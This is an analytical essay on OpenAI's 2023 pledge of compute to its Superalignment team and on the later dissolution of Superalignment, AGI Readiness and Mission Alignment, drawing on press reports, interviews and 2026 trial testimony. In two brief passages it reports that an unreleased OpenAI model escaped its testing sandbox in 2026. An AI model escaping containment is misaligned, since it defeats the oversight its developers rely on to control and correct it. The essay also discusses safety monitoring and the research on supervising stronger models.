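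If she was right, the pledge cost OpenAI very little beyond what it spent on the team. At the crude rate above, 1% to 2% of the 2023 compute was worth $20 million to $40 million a year, and salaries, on the earlier assumption, add $25 million. The total would have been $45 million to $65 million a year, between a tenth and a sixth of the roughly $425 million that the same team would have cost with a fifth of the chips. That is close to the earlier example of a company that secretly funds a tenth of its team. Alexander had reasoned that the pledge was too expensive to be a posture, but this is much less obvious at $50 million a year.

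OpenAI also stood to gain from the pledge, which Leike described to The New Yorker as "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who worry about superintelligence are hard to replace, and some might otherwise have left for a company that seemed to take the risk more seriously.

The New Yorker's account of the months before the announcement also fits this view. Altman had been talking about endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 he dropped the idea and argued for an in-house team. He may have preferred the team because a company can change its own team's budget every quarter but can't easily take back money it has put into an endowment. He may also have had an innocent reason, since outsiders competing for a prize wouldn't have had OpenAI's unreleased models or its chips to work with.

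If the pledge was empty, the date of the dissolution hardly matters. The pledge would have been just as empty if OpenAI had kept Superalignment going until July 2027 on 1% or 2% of the company's compute. The team would still have had a leader and a web page, and journalists would have had no closure to report.

### What OpenAI did pay for

OpenAI put people on the problem as well as chips. Superalignment had about 25 staff by the end, and OpenAI announced that Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, had made the subject his core research focus. A company that wanted only a good reputation would probably have chosen someone it needed less for its next product.

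This is real evidence, but less than the announcement suggested. Sutskever was a cofounder, but his choice to work on alignment is better evidence of his own commitment than of the company's. Many of the staff were also already working on alignment at OpenAI. Leike told Filan that Superalignment basically continued the half of the old alignment team that studied future problems. He expected it to have perhaps 30 people by the end of 2023, but it still had fewer when it closed the following May.

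The team also produced research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which, as Kahn describes them, a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than they are. Leike had explained the idea to Filan that summer. The researchers split a set of problems into easy ones, which a small model gets right, and harder ones, then looked for ways to improve a large model's accuracy on the whole set. If a model can learn from problems people can check and then behave well on those they can't, people don't need to check everything.

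The team also gave millions to outside researchers, according to Best of AI's summary of the TechCrunch report. Those grants are the closest thing to a sunk cost in the story, because OpenAI couldn't recover the money by closing the team.

All of this makes it hard to call the team itself fake, as Mowshowitz does in his heading. It is weaker evidence about the pledge, because OpenAI could do these things with far less than a fifth of its compute. One of Kahn's sources said that the compute shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

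A better defence is that OpenAI still had time. The four years run until July 2027, so more than three of them were left when the team ended, and OpenAI told the senators that it was still upholding the commitment. A slow start could also have been sensible. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's methods was really ready to run at scale. He told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do on how to spend the compute wisely, and that it might need much less than all of it. His timetable gave the team about two years to find the right techniques, after which most of the remaining work would be engineering. A sincere company might well have given such a team 2% in the first year and kept the rest until it had something worth scaling up.

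This explains a small budget better than it explains the refusals. In 2023 Leike was confident that he could get more than 20% if he had a good plan for using it. By the following spring, his team was asking for a fraction of the 20% and often not getting it. The projects may have been weak, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the requests. If the company was holding compute back for later, though, it would presumably have told Leike, and Murati reportedly told him something quite different.

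OpenAI has also made larger sacrifices for safety since then. In August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a closed environment for testing), the company paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* the company's estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use. This figure is unrelated to the pledge's 20%, which was a share of OpenAI's 2023 stock of compute.

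Still, the comparison shows how small the old promise has become. If the overhead applied to only half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, a year of monitoring would use 0.19 gigawatt-years, more than the 0.16 estimated above for the whole pledge. OpenAI could therefore keep the looser version of the promise that it gave the senators without ever returning to the research for which it originally promised the compute. The pause and the monitoring are decent evidence of the company's priorities in 2026, but very weak evidence of whether its executives meant what they wrote in July 2023.

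### What the team's members could know

Nearly everything known about the shortfall comes from people who worked on the team or close to it, most of them anonymous. They are good witnesses to the amounts because they made the requests, received the refusals and knew which chips their experiments ran on.

Some of Kahn's sources also feared that by talking they would lose their jobs or their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to claw back from former employees who criticized it. Altman said that the company had never clawed back equity and was changing the agreements. People who stand to lose money by speaking have less reason to make things up, but these sources had just watched their project close, and resentment could have influenced what they said.

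The three reports may well share sources. Kahn had about six, The New Yorker had four and TechCrunch had at least one, all from a team of about 25 or the people around it. It is therefore safer to treat the reports as one group's account than as three independent confirmations.

But OpenAI could have contradicted that account by publishing a figure, and its reply to the senators was an obvious place to do it. Commercial secrecy may explain why it didn't in 2024. That explanation is weaker now that Friar has published the company's total capacity for each of three years, because the share that went to one small team in 2023 can hardly be more sensitive than the total. OpenAI's silence makes the shortfall more believable, and it seems reasonable to accept that the team got only a small part of what most people thought OpenAI had promised.

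Intent is much harder for the team's researchers to establish. A researcher whose request for chips is refused doesn't know whether the executives never meant to provide them, had changed their minds, or disliked the project. OpenAI decided on the pledge in the first half of 2023, and most of the team probably had no part in that decision.

Leike was closer to the pledge than most. In the summer of 2023 he told Wiblin that it showed OpenAI was "actually really serious about this problem", and pointed out that nobody had forced the company to make it. He may have been deceived, but his statement is some evidence that the promise looked sincere from inside. His later remark about retention doesn't contradict this, because he was describing an effect of the pledge, and a promise can help keep staff whether or not the managers behind it are sincere.

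Murati's reported remark is the most damaging evidence about intent because it came from an executive who had a say over compute. But it is second-hand, since the reporters were paraphrasing a private conversation. "Never realistic" could also mean either that the executives were dishonest and knew in July 2023 that they wouldn't deliver, or that they were careless and promised in good faith more than the company could spare, realizing it only afterwards.

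Whether the pledge was empty from the start or abandoned later matters less than it may seem to an outsider deciding how much to trust the next one, because either way OpenAI took the credit before it had worked out how to deliver the chips. But it matters a great deal for judging whether the company ever cared about the work. A shortage from the very first budget would fit an empty promise, while one that began later would suggest that something inside the company had changed. Kahn's sources disagree about when the shortage began.

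## The view that a sincere commitment lost its backers

Five of the people who described Superalignment's compute shortage to Kahn said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and the company rehired him within days. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted to fire Altman as a board member. On this view, Sutskever and some others at OpenAI meant what the company promised in July 2023, but they lost influence or the company's priorities changed, which left the team short of compute.

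This view treats a company as a coalition. OpenAI published the pledge under one name, but its supporters may have had different reasons. One may have wanted the research, another the recruits it would attract, and a third may have gone along because most of what was promised would be due later. Even if some of them were sincere, that would not bind whoever controlled the chips a year later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the team's first members, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortly after the team closed that OpenAI had wanted a really ambitious effort on alignment and that "Ilya was backing it".

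### Why a sincere plan can fail

A sincere plan can fail even if nobody loses power. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best today but won't be when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a floodplain where a government doesn't want anyone to build. Its best plan is to announce that it won't pay for flood defences. But once houses are there, its best choice is to protect them. People who foresee this will build anyway, unless a law stops them.

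A company's reasons for keeping a promise can also weaken after the promise has attracted staff. Aschenbrenner said that the compute commitment was how OpenAI recruited a lot of people. Before recruits join, the company has reason to plan on delivering the chips both to support the research and to attract them. After they join, the second reason is much weaker, because people who have just changed jobs are slow to change again.

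Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI made the commitment because it recognised that other work, such as a new product, would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research, and it always did.

Suppose a block of chips could produce either safety research worth 40 in several years or a product launch worth 30 this quarter. Managers planning a year ahead choose the research. But if they give double weight to benefits that arrive in the current quarter, the launch will be worth 60 to them when the time comes, so they will choose it instead. They may do the same every quarter while honestly intending to start the research in the next one. A public pledge can prevent this, but only if the penalty for breaking it is worth more than 20 to them, the difference between 60 and 40.

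From outside, these managers look the same as managers who never meant to deliver, because the chips don't arrive in either case. But sincere managers who know they will be tempted to break a pledge have a reason to bind themselves in advance, which insincere managers would want to avoid. OpenAI set no schedule for its pledge, which is slight evidence that the pledge was insincere.

### From the board crisis to the end of the team

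No one has said that the board fired Altman over Superalignment's chips. Helen Toner, another board member who voted to fire him, testified that there was "no one single cause" and pointed to his honesty, his candor and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). So when OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, one of the team's two leaders was already thinking about removing the chief executive. Even if both men sincerely supported the pledge, their alliance was shaky.

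When OpenAI's staff rebelled against the firing, Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He later said he did it to keep the company from being destroyed. He lost his board seat anyway and, according to Kahn, never came back to work, though he formally remained an employee until May 2024. Some reports said he was leading Superalignment remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to the team's work. They also said nobody else on the team had enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Because OpenAI revised its compute budget every quarter, the team would have felt his absence almost immediately.

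Leike was still there, but he was probably not in a strong position either. Aschenbrenner thought Leike was one of the two most senior people who hadn't signed the employees' letter. Aschenbrenner hadn't signed it either, and OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He says that before he was fired, a lawyer asked him what he had done during the board crisis and whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for leaking, which he disputes. If he is right about the questions, somebody at OpenAI still had doubts about the whole team months after the crisis.

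The crisis also removed people who might have enforced the pledge. OpenAI's nonprofit board could hire and fire the chief executive, so its members could in principle have pressed him to keep a public promise. Several members who had voted against Altman left the board after he returned.

On Tuesday, 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). That Friday, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the team and was spreading the members across its research efforts, according to 10News. If the change had begun weeks earlier, as the company told reporters, the resignations didn't cause the closure, and Leike may have resigned partly because he knew it was coming.

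In a series of posts that Friday, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" until he "reached a breaking point", according to CNN (2024). He said safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Over the previous few months, his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. That timing fits a decline after the board crisis better than a constant shortage since July.

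### When the shortage began

One of Kahn's sources disagreed with the five who said that access to compute worsened after the crisis, saying instead that the problems had plagued the team from the beginning. That would fit an empty pledge better. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a problem that worsened in November must have existed before then. And the team never got close to the promised 20%, so Sutskever hadn't secured it even while he still had influence.

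He had little time to do it, though, because the crisis came only about four and a half months after the announcement. If OpenAI budgets by calendar quarter, it set one full budget for the team in that time, for October to December 2023, and two more before the team closed. A sincere company might easily give a new team too little in its first full quarter. The dispute therefore depends on how the first budget compares with the later two, and OpenAI hasn't published any of them.

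Aschenbrenner's account supports the view that OpenAI changed course after the pledge. He spoke of "some reprioritization" following the crisis and of a decision not to keep the compute commitment, which implies that OpenAI had at some point intended to keep it. He also said he turned down nearly $1 million in equity because he didn't want to sign an agreement limiting his freedom to criticize the company. But he gave no date for the decision and had his own quarrel with OpenAI. He may also be one of Kahn's anonymous sources, in which case his interview adds detail to Kahn's reporting but doesn't independently confirm it.

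There is decent evidence that Sutskever himself was sincere. He testified in 2026 that the team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. His testimony helped Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, even though Sutskever held a stake in the company. The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation* put that stake at $7 billion.

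Most likely, both views are partly right. Sutskever and Leike meant the promise, the rest of the leadership had never really agreed to provide the computing power, and Sutskever's standing got the team more than it would otherwise have had. This also fits Mira Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic, since she may not have shared their intentions. But if so, the pledge was weak evidence about OpenAI even while its backers were still there. A company whose leaders broadly wanted the research could have lost Sutskever and still given his team the chips it was promised.

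It also means that the important news came in November 2023, not when the team closed the following May. Outsiders could see in November that the team's most powerful supporter had lost a very public fight with the chief executive, and they had good reason to trust the pledge less from then on.

### Campbell's account of a slower change

Rosie Campbell, who worked on the AGI Readiness team, described a more gradual shift. She testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI, Altman and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she said the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products over her years there. She had also worried that the board members who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

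When OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, it gave the members a chance to find other jobs in the company. She saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She told the court that it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission "without that kind of work being done".

In cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That may be true of a team that mostly gave advice, but it is much less true of Superalignment, which planned to run automated researchers at enormous scale. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's argument at the trial that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money for safe and powerful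 AI. For Superalignment he had a point, because the team couldn't get a fifth of the company's chips unless somebody paid for them. But the need for money doesn't explain why OpenAI would refuse the team a larger share of the chips it already had.

Campbell's testimony is good evidence that a safety employee saw priorities change, but weaker evidence of when or why. Musk's lawyers called her because her account suited their case. The report of her testimony is also unreliable on dates, since it says she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment, which had already closed that May. The judge had told both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity, according to Fortune (2026). Campbell could therefore describe where OpenAI put its effort, but the trial could not establish whether its technology had become more dangerous as a result.

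If priorities drifted over several years, the board crisis may have mattered less than Kahn's sources thought. Superalignment might still have lost its compute by 2025, though more slowly, if Sutskever had kept his job.

### Salib's argument from the resignations

Five days after OpenAI confirmed the team's end, the law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, tried to work out what had happened inside the company from the people who left. Besides Sutskever and Leike, he discussed Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI. His argument has four steps:

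1. These people sincerely believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous.
2. For someone with that belief, OpenAI is arguably the best place in the world to work, because it has the best models to study, great resources and a good position from which to raise the alarm.
3. By leaving, they gave up perhaps their best chance to make progress on the problem they consider most important.
4. They would do that only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work.

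Salib is treating a resignation as a costly signal, since a researcher who is merely annoyed wouldn't give up so much.

Salib rejects the explanation that safety work had become unnecessary and the team's leaders were trying to stay relevant, because Sutskever and Leike could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable without leaving OpenAI. He also finds it unlikely that OpenAI had been "just kidding all along" about the risk, because companies don't normally advertise that their products might kill their customers, and makers of cigarettes and opioids did the opposite. This is a fair point about customers, but the pledge was also aimed at researchers who already feared superintelligence, and talking about the danger is a sensible way to recruit them.

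The third step is weaker than it looked in May 2024, because a resignation is weaker evidence of how far support had fallen when the researcher has good alternatives. Leike went to Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) notes, where he could also work with some of the most capable models in the world. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised more than $3 billion, according to The Next Web. Suppose a researcher values a job at OpenAI at 10 when the company fully supports the work. If the next-best job is worth 3, the researcher would leave only if support collapsed. If a rival offers a job worth 9, a drop from 10 to 8 is enough.

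Salib's argument also has a selection problem, because it uses the people who left and ignores those who stayed. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of OpenAI's safety staff had gone within several months, so about half had stayed. People with the darkest view of a company tend to leave first and say the most about it. Some who stayed may have thought OpenAI was still serious about safety, while others may have been waiting for their shares. But if Kokotajlo's estimate is roughly right, a few unusually pessimistic people can't account for all the departures, and the safety staff probably thought something at OpenAI had changed for the worse.

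Personal conflict explains much of Sutskever's departure. He had spent a year gathering evidence against his chief executive, voted to fire him and lost, and he would probably have left under almost any safety policy. On leaving, he also said he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial", and he endorsed its leaders, according to Hetzner. That statement committed him to nothing, and OpenAI's exit agreements gave departing staff a financial reason to be polite. But it does not fit well with Salib's picture of an expert raising the alarm.

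Leike's resignation is better evidence. He may have been on poor terms with Altman too, but his complaints were specific, and Kahn's sources supported the one about compute. He could presumably have joined a rival in 2023, but he stayed and told interviewers that OpenAI was serious about the problem. So by May 2024, either the company had changed or he had learned something about it.

Salib's "no longer" is accurate only if OpenAI's commitment was once sincere. People resign both when they discover that a promise was empty and when a company abandons a real one, so the resignations are weak evidence of whether OpenAI ever took the pledge seriously. Kahn's evidence about the timing of the shortage is more useful.

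OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about which research was best without caring less about the risk. When Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike, they called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Many sensible researchers would favor that approach, although Altman and Brockman had an obvious reason to defend it that week.

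Salib thinks such a change of view would be no excuse. Closing the team after ten months was "wildly irresponsible", he writes, however much the company had learned. That is a reasonable criticism, but managers can be reckless about a danger they believe in, so it doesn't show that they had stopped believing in it. Aschenbrenner has a better reply. He accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how much compute the team should have had, but points out that OpenAI had made a public commitment and used it to recruit. People who took a job because of that commitment couldn't rely on it much if it lasted only until the managers changed their minds.

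If the defence is right and Altman and Brockman only changed their minds about which safety research works best, OpenAI's other safety teams should have gained roughly as much compute as Superalignment lost. Outsiders could check this if they had access to the compute budgets.

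## The view that dissolving a team is ordinary reorganisation

Each time OpenAI closed one of these teams, the company or the team's leader said that the staff were moving to other teams, and OpenAI described the end of Mission Alignment as routine. On this view, outsiders mistook a reorganisation for a change in OpenAI's priorities, and the closures don't imply that anyone made an empty promise in July 2023 or lost a fight that November.

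OpenAI had reasons to reorganise. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, it had about 770 employees when its board fired Sam Altman and 1,700 less than a year later. When several senior people left in September 2024, Telangana Today reported, Altman wrote that leadership changes are a natural part of companies, especially ones that grow so quickly.

OpenAI also closes teams that have nothing to do with safety. In November 2026 it disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers to other teams, as Shao reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026). The company had changed its thinking about how to build general-purpose robots because its general AI models were starting to run them, so few people would conclude that it had lost interest in robots.

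### The defence of May 2024

Altman and Brockman posted a joint reply the day after Leike's public criticism, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). A technology forum reposted the full text as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They began by writing that OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before this was popular, and had released GPT-4 safely and kept improving the model's behavior afterwards. They also promised that safety work would grow with the stakes of each new model.

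Brockman and Altman also argued for a different kind of safety work. They expected people to move from using a single model that reads and writes text to using systems of several models and tools that act on a person's behalf. Making those systems safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", including care about what the models are connected to while they train. The people who train a model make most of those choices, so this is an argument for having safety researchers close to them. It also explains why Brockman and Altman wanted the tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

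They kept Superalignment's subject on their list of hard problems, which included scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check), and they promised to keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales". They also wrote that it would be fine if OpenAI's safety standards delayed its releases. That was easy to say in May 2024, although OpenAI did pause some frontier training two years later.

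But when Leike complained that OpenAI's Superalignment team had struggled to get chips, Altman and Brockman answered with a general philosophy of safety. Their reply didn't mention the team, its compute, its closure or a reorganisation.

OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm. Two weeks after the resignations, Aaron Holmes of The Information defended the move in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Several AI safety experts had told him that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

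Holmes also thought the critics had good reason to be sceptical, because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI had just announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, but its members were Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board. So even a sympathetic reporter thought the researchers might do better work in the new arrangement but have less protection from the chief executive.

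### Embedded and separate teams

Embedding safety researchers means putting them in the teams that build the models, under those teams' managers. Most of the benefit comes from timing. A separate team may not get a model until it is nearly finished, when the company has already chosen the training data, used most of the compute and planned the launch. An embedded researcher can test early versions, notice that a training method is rewarding the model for misleading people, and get the method changed that week. The builders may also listen more readily to a colleague than to an outsider who objects just before the launch.

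OpenAI made this case more explicitly in July 2026, when it merged its safety and research teams under one manager, Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that coordinating safety work was therefore harder than ever (Zeff, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, 2026). Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He has a point about speed, because if a company releases a model every month and a separate team needs six weeks to test one, the team's advice will always be late.

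Faster releases also put more pressure on embedded researchers to approve a model, because the manager who decides their promotions is waiting to launch it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports a similar argument from critics of the merger, who said a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product.

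A separate team also has its own budget. Its leader can use the team's chips for a year on a problem that no current product has, whereas an embedded researcher has to persuade a manager who needs the same chips for the next model.

A separate safety team also gives the company somebody who looks at all the risks together. Suppose an embedded researcher finds that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computers, but decides this is acceptable because the model will run in a closed environment. Another researcher, on the team that builds the model's tools, knows it will have internet access but hasn't seen the hacking results. Neither has a reason to stop the launch, though someone who knew both facts would.

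A reader who had co-written a book on the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster compared OpenAI with BP in a comment on Obsolete's article. The reader argued that BP had removed so much redundancy for efficiency that nobody was left who could say no, and that OpenAI was reorganising in the same way. It's a fair warning, but OpenAI's dissolved teams were never in a strong position to say no, so closing them removed less of a check than the comparison suggests.

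An example with invented numbers shows how the choice can go either way. Suppose a new model has ten serious flaws. Seven are easy to fix during training, and the other three would delay the launch no matter when anyone found them. Embedded researchers get all seven easy flaws fixed, but their manager is also responsible for the launch date, so they win only one of the three arguments for delay. A separate team sees the model late, when four of the seven have become too hard to fix. Its leader isn't responsible for the launch, so the team wins all three arguments for delay.

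| Arrangement | Cheap flaws fixed (of 7) | Costly flaws fixed (of 3) | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded researchers | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Separate team | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Embedding safety researchers leaves fewer flaws, but the two that remain are ones the company didn't want to delay a launch to fix. If those are the most dangerous flaws, the separate team did better. A company could avoid the choice by embedding most of its safety researchers and keeping a small central team with the power to delay a launch, although it would have to pay for both.

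Embedding therefore works best for problems that show up in the model a company is currently building. Superalignment worked on systems that didn't exist yet, so it had less to gain from sitting with the people finishing the next product. Embedding could still have helped, because the team's experiments needed good models and researchers inside the main research arm may have found those easier to get. But the team's main complaint was a shortage of chips, and embedding solves that only if the new managers value the research more than the old ones did.

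### Brundage's reasons for leaving

The end of AGI Readiness fits the view of dissolution as ordinary reorganisation better. Brundage had been at OpenAI for more than six years and described advising the executives and the board as "essentially my dream job". He gave several related reasons for leaving and said they were hard to rank.

He wanted to work on questions that affect the whole AI industry, and he had no time for many of them at OpenAI. He also wanted to publish more freely. He found it hard to write about everything he considered important because OpenAI was so prominent and its staff's work had to pass so many kinds of review. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he said "the constraints have become too much".

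OpenAI had already had a dispute of this kind before the board crisis, when Altman criticized Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticized the company (Fortune, 2024). The paper was *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET study of costly signals.

Brundage also wanted to be more independent. He thought it was hard to be impartial about a company while working closely with its people every day, and that outsiders were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He also felt he had done much of what he came to do. He had told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, and he believed he could do more for the rest of the world's readiness from outside.

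The most quoted line of his post is that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't ready either. By "ready" he meant able to develop, release and govern increasingly capable AI safely and for everyone's benefit. He didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. He treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question, which would depend on regulation, each company's safety culture and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He considered OpenAI's recent additions to its board a step in the right direction.

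Brundage wrote that working at OpenAI was one of the most useful things most people could hope to do, and that he was glad to see the company investing more in its safety culture. He did not present his departure as a protest against a broken pledge, and OpenAI had not promised his team a specific amount of resources. The company offered to support his next project with funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review his work before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

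Obsolete was suspicious of this friendly tone. The article noted that OpenAI was reportedly trying to become a for-profit company just as Brundage left. It quoted a commentator who found it odd that he should have nothing more to tell the executives and concluded that they hadn't been listening. The article also suggested that if Brundage thought OpenAI's culture could still improve, he might keep quiet about any frustration to avoid scaring off the safety-minded people who might improve it.

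This may be right, but it's very hard to test, because Brundage would have written much the same post whether he was content or just being tactful. Obsolete admits that he may have had few complaints. His remark about publishing limits is better evidence of friction, since he made it himself and it lost him some goodwill.

Brundage's reasons for leaving don't explain why the team had to end. OpenAI could have appointed another senior adviser, especially if its leaders agreed that the company wasn't ready. The advice he had given would also go out of date as the models improved.

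The way OpenAI divided up the team gives this view some support. The economists were already a sub-team, and they moved as a group. That looks like a sensible reorganisation, because the same people kept doing the same kind of work under a specialist. Outsiders know much less about the rest of the team, because Brundage didn't name the teams they would join.

### What Mission Alignment did

Josh Achiam had been at OpenAI since 2017, mostly as a safety researcher, when Altman announced him as Head of Mission Alignment in September 2024, the same day Mira Murati said she was leaving. Achiam would report to Altman and work across the company "to ensure that we get all pieces (and culture) right", as quoted in Telangana Today.

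Journalists have described the resulting team in incompatible ways. The headline of a February 2026 TechCrunch article, reposted as *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, describes a team that focused on "safe" and "trustworthy" AI development. The article's opening, as quoted by Ftrain, describes a team designed to communicate the company's mission to the public and its own employees. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor.

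The Next Web's label is hard to defend, because Mission Alignment was far smaller and, as Platformer reported, had the job of promoting the mission. Communication was probably most of its work. But OpenAI called the team a support function only when closing it, and had an obvious reason to make it sound unimportant. Altman's description in 2024 was broader, and Brundage probably would not have arranged to pass policy projects to a team that only explained things. The team most likely did other work as well, which makes its end slightly more informative than that of a communications office and far less informative than the end of Superalignment.

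When OpenAI closed the team, Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", studying how the world will change in response to AI. He planned to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at OpenAI, and it was unclear whether he would have a team. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the other members were doing similar work in different parts of the company, but couldn't say where. The spokesperson attributed the change to the routine reorganisations of a fast-moving company.

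OpenAI's claim that the team's former members do similar work in their new posts may well be true, but a company that had quietly dropped the work would say the same thing. Outsiders could check the claim if they knew the new posts, but OpenAI didn't name them.

Achiam kept his new title for less than five months. *OpenAI再失一名元老* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that he announced in July 2026 that he was leaving. OpenAI had meanwhile hired Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to lead a team called Strategic Futures, and the two were to overlap briefly for a handover. So work on the subject seems to have continued after Achiam's departure, though under someone who had never been on the original team.

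### What should turn up elsewhere

If a dissolution is only a reorganisation, outsiders should be able to find the team's tasks, people, resources and authority elsewhere in the company. Tasks and people are the easiest to trace, since researchers publish papers and update their profiles. Resources and authority matter at least as much, because a researcher who keeps the same title but loses most of their computing chips, or can no longer get a meeting with the chief executive, isn't doing the same job.

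The three teams had different things to lose, so the view makes different predictions about them.

| Team | Tasks | People | Resources | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | About 25 staff | At least the compute it had been using, with the rest of the pledge to come | Leaders senior enough to argue for chips |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on the readiness of OpenAI and the world | Economists and policy researchers | Time for research that no product needs | Direct access to executives and the board |
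| Mission Alignment | Promoting the mission, plus projects from AGI Readiness | Six or seven staff | Staff time | A leader who reported to Altman |

Some people leave whenever a company reorganises, and a good manager may use the occasion to stop a project that wasn't working. So the view that dissolving a team is ordinary reorganisation would still be right if OpenAI lost a few researchers and replaced them, or ended a weak project and gave its chips to a better one on the same problem. It would be wrong if the people stayed but moved to product work, or if the research continued with a fraction of the compute. Rosie Campbell testified that she could find no place at OpenAI for the work she had done on AGI Readiness. This counts against the view, although one person's search doesn't settle what happened to a whole team.

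A sincere company can also make these predictions easy to check by saying, on the day of the closure, who takes over each task and how much compute goes with it. This would take little effort and would reassure critics who suspect it has dropped the work. OpenAI came closest to doing this for the economists, where it had a good answer. Its vagueness about the other staff may be ordinary corporate secrecy, but it leaves outsiders with little reason to accept the benign explanation.

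### One reorganisation after another

Each closure looks fairly ordinary on its own, but as the list grows it gets harder to believe that all of them were. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams before the merger of July 2026, after which Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company had also lost its head of ethics and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios also relayed a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" just as those models were found to have escaped their sandboxes. The Financial Times' disputed report about Preparedness followed days later.

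The number of changes doesn't prove much without a comparison. If OpenAI's product and research teams also last about a year and a half, then its safety teams are changing at the company's normal rate. The robotics team shows that OpenAI closes other teams too, and the same Axios article was mainly about executives outside safety. But outsiders would need the history of many teams, not just one, to calculate how often teams close.

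The direction of the changes is more useful evidence. Ordinary reorganisation should sometimes give safety staff more independence and sometimes less. If both were equally likely, three changes in a row would all reduce it by chance one time in eight, which is suspicious but far from conclusive. The three changes may also have a common and sincere cause, since a company that believes in embedding will close separate teams whenever it can.

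OpenAI has also created safety teams. In 2023 it stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three groups, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The following year it created Mission Alignment and the board's safety committee. A company steadily getting rid of its safety teams would not have needed to set up new ones, unless it wanted the reputation that came with them.

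The safety teams are now further from the chief executive in the chain of command, though. Altman had handed safety to Chen by the spring of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. Since July the safety teams have reported to Glaese, who reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. That puts two managers between Altman and the safety teams, whereas in 2024 The Information had raised the concern that he was gathering too much power over safety. The change could be healthy delegation to people who understand the research, but it also means a safety lead who wants to delay a launch must first convince two people whose main job is building models.

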